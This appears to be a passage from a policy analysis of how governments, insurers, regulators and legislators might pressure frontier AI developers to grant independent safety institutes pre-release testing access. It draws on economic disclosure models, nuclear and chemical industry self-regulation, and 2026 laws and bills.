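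The Paris Call's signatories have already agreed to put non-sensitive results, in a standard format, in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The repository would make selective publication harder if it had to include every completed test. Otherwise, developers or testers could leave results out, and readers might see only the flattering ones, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model.

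Public lists are probably the easiest remedy. For each major model, an institute could publish the date it asked for access, the developer's reply, and the date and type of any access given. A list covering every developer would be less provocative than a complaint about one company. It would also have made the Mythos 5.1 refusal public without newspaper sources.

In the earlier model of a developer's choice, suppose a developer already accepts one tester with a rate of 0.4. Admitting a second, independent tester with the same rate raises the combined rate by 0.24. With the values in the starting case, this adds 4.8 to the developer's expected loss, while cooperation with the second tester is worth 2. The developer would therefore refuse unless it expected to lose at least 2.8 in trust or sales by doing so. A list can cause that loss only if customers, investors or ministers read it and care.

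| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness | Does it need a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Ends the developer's choice of tester | Doesn't suit national institutes | Yes, or developers can leave |
| Common minimum tests | Raises the most lenient tester's rate | Makes testers' mistakes more alike | Only to make developers take part |
| Mutual access to results | Lets one tester publish what another can't | Depends on contracts and secrecy rules | Usually not |
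| Public lists | Exposes refusals | Works only if people react | Only to make developers declare refusals |

### American testing first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make AISI wait for access to new models. In this case a government, rather than a developer, was trying to decide which institute would see the models first. Stan reports that when asked why, a senior official told Politico, "Because they're American companies."

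Testing in sequence need not do much harm if AISI still gets the model before release, because the second institute might find something the first had missed. But the second would have less time. If a developer allowed six weeks for all testing and the American institute used 30 days, AISI would have 12 days left, enough for automated tests but not for a thorough attack by experts.

The order also affects what the public learns. If American testers privately reported a flaw and the developer fixed it, AISI would receive the repaired version and might truthfully publish a clean result. Users would be safer, but the public would not know that the developer had nearly released a dangerous model.

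If AISI got the model only after its release, or never, the American institute would be the only one of the two to test it beforehand. But while the White House's halt on that institute's reports lasts, its disclosure rate for American models is effectively zero. A developer that complied with the White House's request would end up with the tester least able to embarrass it, even if it hadn't sought one out. A developer that wanted to avoid AISI could cite the same request as its reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell its real motive.

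Most remedies for shopping between testers would do little here, because random assignment and compulsory fees bind companies but not the White House. A public list would still help if it recorded whether a developer or a government had asked for the delay.

An agreement between governments would address the problem directly, but Washington has shown little interest in one. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that France proposed a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks, but the United States declined to join the other six members in a statement on it. An American official called the plan vague and feared needless bureaucracy. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that Washington wanted to wait for the results of its own assessment and that France intended to try again in December.

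## Pressure on developers before testing becomes compulsory

A testing institute with no powers can't punish a developer for refusing access, but customers, ministers, insurers, regulators and legislators can, because they all control something that OpenAI or Anthropic wants. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, anything they take from a developer that refuses a test adds to R, which is what the developer loses by refusing. An R of 6 was enough to raise the share of serious flaws a tester could publish from 10% to 40%.

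### What a developer could lose

Bad publicity is the easiest threat to make. An institute, a parliamentary committee or a newspaper can tell the public that a developer has refused a test, which may reduce the developer's sales and the public's trust in it. Parliamentarians did something similar to Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Financial Times did so to Anthropic over Mythos 5.1, with no obvious damage to either business.

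In June 1989, the US government first published how much of each toxic chemical large factories released. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in this register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the first day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors had comparable figures for every company, whereas nobody publishes a full list of how AI developers respond to requests for testing.

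Governments can also refuse to buy untested models. If a ministry used only models that AISI or CAISI had tested, a developer that refused testing would lose it as a customer. Developers want government customers enough that in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their chatbots for $1. The Trump administration has used its buying power for other purposes. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of political neutrality. In early 2026 the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop limits on military uses.

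Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's AISI help set testing requirements for AI that the government buys for critical infrastructure. They mainly want to create demand for British testing firms, but such a rule would also give developers a reason to accept tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much harsher penalty. Governments would stop developers that do not submit to oversight from accumulating the advanced chips needed to train the largest models. The US restricts exports of such chips but has not made American developers' access to them depend on testing.

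Insurers could push developers to accept testing by charging untested ones more or refusing to cover them, but this has hardly begun in AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. An insurer that excludes AI claims has no reason to ask for tests. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties insurance to audits, but it focuses on companies that sell AI agents. No insurer is publicly known to require a government test of a frontier model.

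A regulator can use its own powers to support a tester. If a developer turned AISI away, for example, the European Commission could formally demand access to the same model and fine the developer for refusing. The Commission's AI Office opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2026 over its report on the Hugging Face attack, not over a refused test.

Legislators can threaten to make testing compulsory. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that companies restrain themselves to make new rules less likely. They found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. By their reasoning, a developer might offer just enough access to keep a law from passing. The US institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic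 in August 2024, the same week California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed. Nobody has shown that the bill influenced the agreements.

A more believable threat of compulsory testing adds more to R. Suppose compulsory testing would cost a developer 120, in the model's units, and one refusal raises the chance of a law by five percentage points. R is then 5% of 120, or 6. If the refusal raises the chance by only one point because a veto is likely, R is 1.2, and the tester can publish 16% of serious flaws instead of 40%.

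The White House has made some of these threats less believable. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had already directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

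### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of how to combine persuasion with threats. It arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, it can escalate to a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, revocation. The regulator starts at the base with nearly every firm, moves up only when a firm won't cooperate, and comes back down when the firm reforms.

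Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator that punishes first wastes money and makes well-meaning managers resentful, while one that only ever persuades lets calculating managers take advantage of it. Most managers will comply at the persuasion stage if they can see that sanctions would escalate. Persuasion therefore works best when the regulator can impose severe sanctions, even if it seldom does. The regulator also needs intermediate sanctions, because firms know that a regulator whose only sanction is closing them down will rarely dare to use it.

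AISI can apply only mild pressure. It can talk to a developer, ask again in writing, and hope that ministers or newspapers complain. The American government has severe measures but lacks intermediate ones. In June 2026 it could order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, yet it has no warning or modest fine to use against a developer that declines a CAISI test.

### When silence counts as bad news

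Even if officials do nothing, customers could punish a developer that refuses testing by assuming the worst. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why customers should make that assumption.

Suppose AI models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its model's score and can prove it at no cost by taking a test. If every developer declined, customers would assume an average score of 50, so every developer with a higher score would take the test. Customers would then know that the untested models scored between 0 and 50, and would assume an average of 25, so developers above 25 would take the test too. This would continue until every developer except the one with the worst model had taken the test without being compelled, and customers would assume that any untested model had the lowest score.

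The process stops early if some developers have innocent reasons for refusing. Suppose a quarter of developers can't take the test, perhaps because a government forbids it, and their models are as good as everyone else's. Customers can't tell these developers from those with something to hide. They therefore assume that an untested model scores 33, and the worst third of the remaining developers can refuse the test without being singled out.

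Hidden refusals have a similar effect. If no developer has an innocent reason to refuse, but half the customers never learn who refused, those customers still assume a score of 50 for untested models. With these numbers, the worst third of developers again do better by refusing.

Evidence from ordinary markets suggests that buyers are too trusting. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets before and after an American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, the low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the high-fat ones didn't, as the theory predicts. But the fattiest dressings lost market share once the law required labels on them, which means many buyers had not assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found the same mistake in laboratory experiments, where people overestimated the scores that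 senders withheld.

AI testing had two problems in 2026. The public did not know about the Mythos 5.1 refusal at first, and the US government may have asked for the refusal.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that its members had to join. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness with neighbours. No outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that failed to.

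Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the public register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 factories owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every factory with others of its size in the same industry. Dirtier firms and well-known firms were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than other firms after the programme began, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly.

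In a later study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion. They estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9%, compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Firms chose whether to join, so neither study is as convincing as a randomised trial. But both contradict the hope that a shared promise will improve behaviour without outside checks or penalties.

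A weak member could benefit from the programme's good reputation without paying for improvements. AI developers face a similar temptation to refuse testing. If one developer's refusal makes a strict law more likely, that law would burden all developers, but the one refusing considers only its own share of the burden.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

American nuclear operators had the same problem and handled it better. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, so an operator with a poor grade is embarrassed in front of its peers.

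Operators accept this partly because they depend on one another. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that a second serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. They also have a financial reason, because their joint insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. In addition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant.

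At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure failed on its own but helped once the regulator, the NRC, had made it expensive to ignore. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

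Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a plant, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same decade, and every shutdown cost the operator money. Still, neither INPO nor the NRC caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in time. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the top of the reactor vessel.

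Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly and are unlikely to let each other's engineers in. They also have no insurer like the one the nuclear operators had, and no American regulator can close them for poor safety. An AI incident as damaging as Three Mile Island might change that, but the attack on Hugging Face has so far led to little more than promises and the use of outside evaluators whom the developers chose.

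### What the law required by December 2026

| Measure | Status | Who tests or audits | Can they compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission or its experts | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect since June 2026 | US security agencies | No |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | An external auditor | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Independent auditors | The law requires an audit, but not by a government institute |
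| California SB 813 | Approvals due by 2028 | State-approved verifiers | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Federally licensed verifiers | Yes, for the largest developers |
| UK cyber bill amendment | Tabled in October 2026 | Ministers, with details undecided | Possibly |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If a developer's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a model off the European market.

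These powers cover models on the EU market, so they don't guarantee a test before release. They would have been of little use for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Officials who have powers also aren't always firm, as the bank examiners at the New York Fed showed. The Commission has not publicly used its power to demand access to a model.

Executive Order 14409 gives American agencies up to 30 days with a model, but only if the developer takes part. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as one run by the nonprofit MITRE, act as outside assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers' money, but they would still see only the models developers submitted.

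The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a promise that no court can enforce. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord morally binding. Like Responsible Care, it has no stated penalty, though it does include an outside auditor.

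American states have mostly created markets for private auditors. Illinois requires audits, while California's SB 813 only sets up a system for approving verifiers and doesn't make any developer hire one, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. They add that a companion bill would require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, and that Connecticut has begun a pilot in which it may choose up to five verifiers. None of these measures gives CAISI or AISI access to a model. They could weaken a government institute's position, because a developer with an auditor's report can more easily tell the public that it doesn't need another test.

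Labour's 2024 election manifesto called for binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later the government had not introduced a bill to do that. Each further promise without a bill makes the threat of regulation less believable. The October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may give ministers power to inspect developers' systems and penalise developers that refuse. AISI would gain only if ministers used this power to support its requests.

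### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report incidents. Only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier to assess them continuously. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, these developers are companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

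The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. According to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system of private verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools it can use before a catastrophe is imminent, which would sit in the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

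Verifiers under the Act would have much stronger rights than Apollo has under its contract with OpenAI. But each developer would hire its own verifier, and the bill relies on federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules to keep verifiers honest. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, which is closer to compulsory access for a testing institute. A separate part of the package that led to the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would have made the centre's position more secure, but its guidelines for developers would have been voluntary.

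*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trahan has been rewriting it. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports, which gave developers one reason to support it, but her new outline would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says she may go ahead without Obernolte.

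Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Trump opposes binding rules and recently declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects many proposals to fail before the 2028 elections for these reasons, and because Democrats disagree about what they want.

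Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that Democrats could fund CAISSI properly by attaching a provision to a bill that Trump can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. The money would help the centre test more models, but developers would still not have to supply them.

Hearings are a more immediate threat because they don't need the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. In January, the same members will control committees that can subpoena documents and witnesses. Wiblin suggests asking companies under oath whether they have run safety tests "with results so embarrassing that they didn't publish them". A committee could also ask why a developer had refused an institute access. Few companies would want to fight a subpoena in public, although the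 Justice Department can decline to prosecute people who defy one and a civil case takes time.

### Whether threats make developers share less

Threats could make engineers less frank with testers. If a careless remark to AISI might lead to a subpoena or a fine, developers will have their lawyers join the weekly calls.

Threatening developers with compulsory testing could make users less safe. Suppose 20 of 100 AI models have a serious flaw, and a tester on friendly terms with the developers finds 16 of them. The developers repair all 16, but the tester can publish only two findings without losing access. Now suppose a threat adds 6 to R, while colder relations reduce the benefit of cooperating from 2 to 1. The tester can then publish seven findings. But if wary engineers help it less and it finds only ten of the flawed models, the other ten reach the public, compared with four before. Users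 are then less safe, even though the public is better informed, unless the extra publicity makes developers more careful.

This comparison assumes that the developers would have cooperated without a threat. If they would have refused, a threat would let even a coldly received tester find ten flaws before release that it would otherwise have missed. Threats therefore make most sense against developers that are refusing or about to refuse, which is also when they should be used under the enforcement pyramid.

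In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the environmental regulator that they would police themselves. Factories were more likely to keep that promise when the regulator watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. The factories weren't randomly assigned, so hidden differences between them may explain part of these results. Still, the study suggests that standing powers over every developer would do less harm to cooperation than a threat aimed at one company during negotiations.

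Nuclear plant operators kept telling INPO's inspectors about their mistakes because the inspectors kept these conversations confidential and the power to close plants belonged to the NRC. AISI could have a similar relationship with a regulator. INPO's secrecy also left the public unable to tell good plants from bad ones, but a testing institute could avoid this by publishing its test results while keeping its conversations with engineers confidential.
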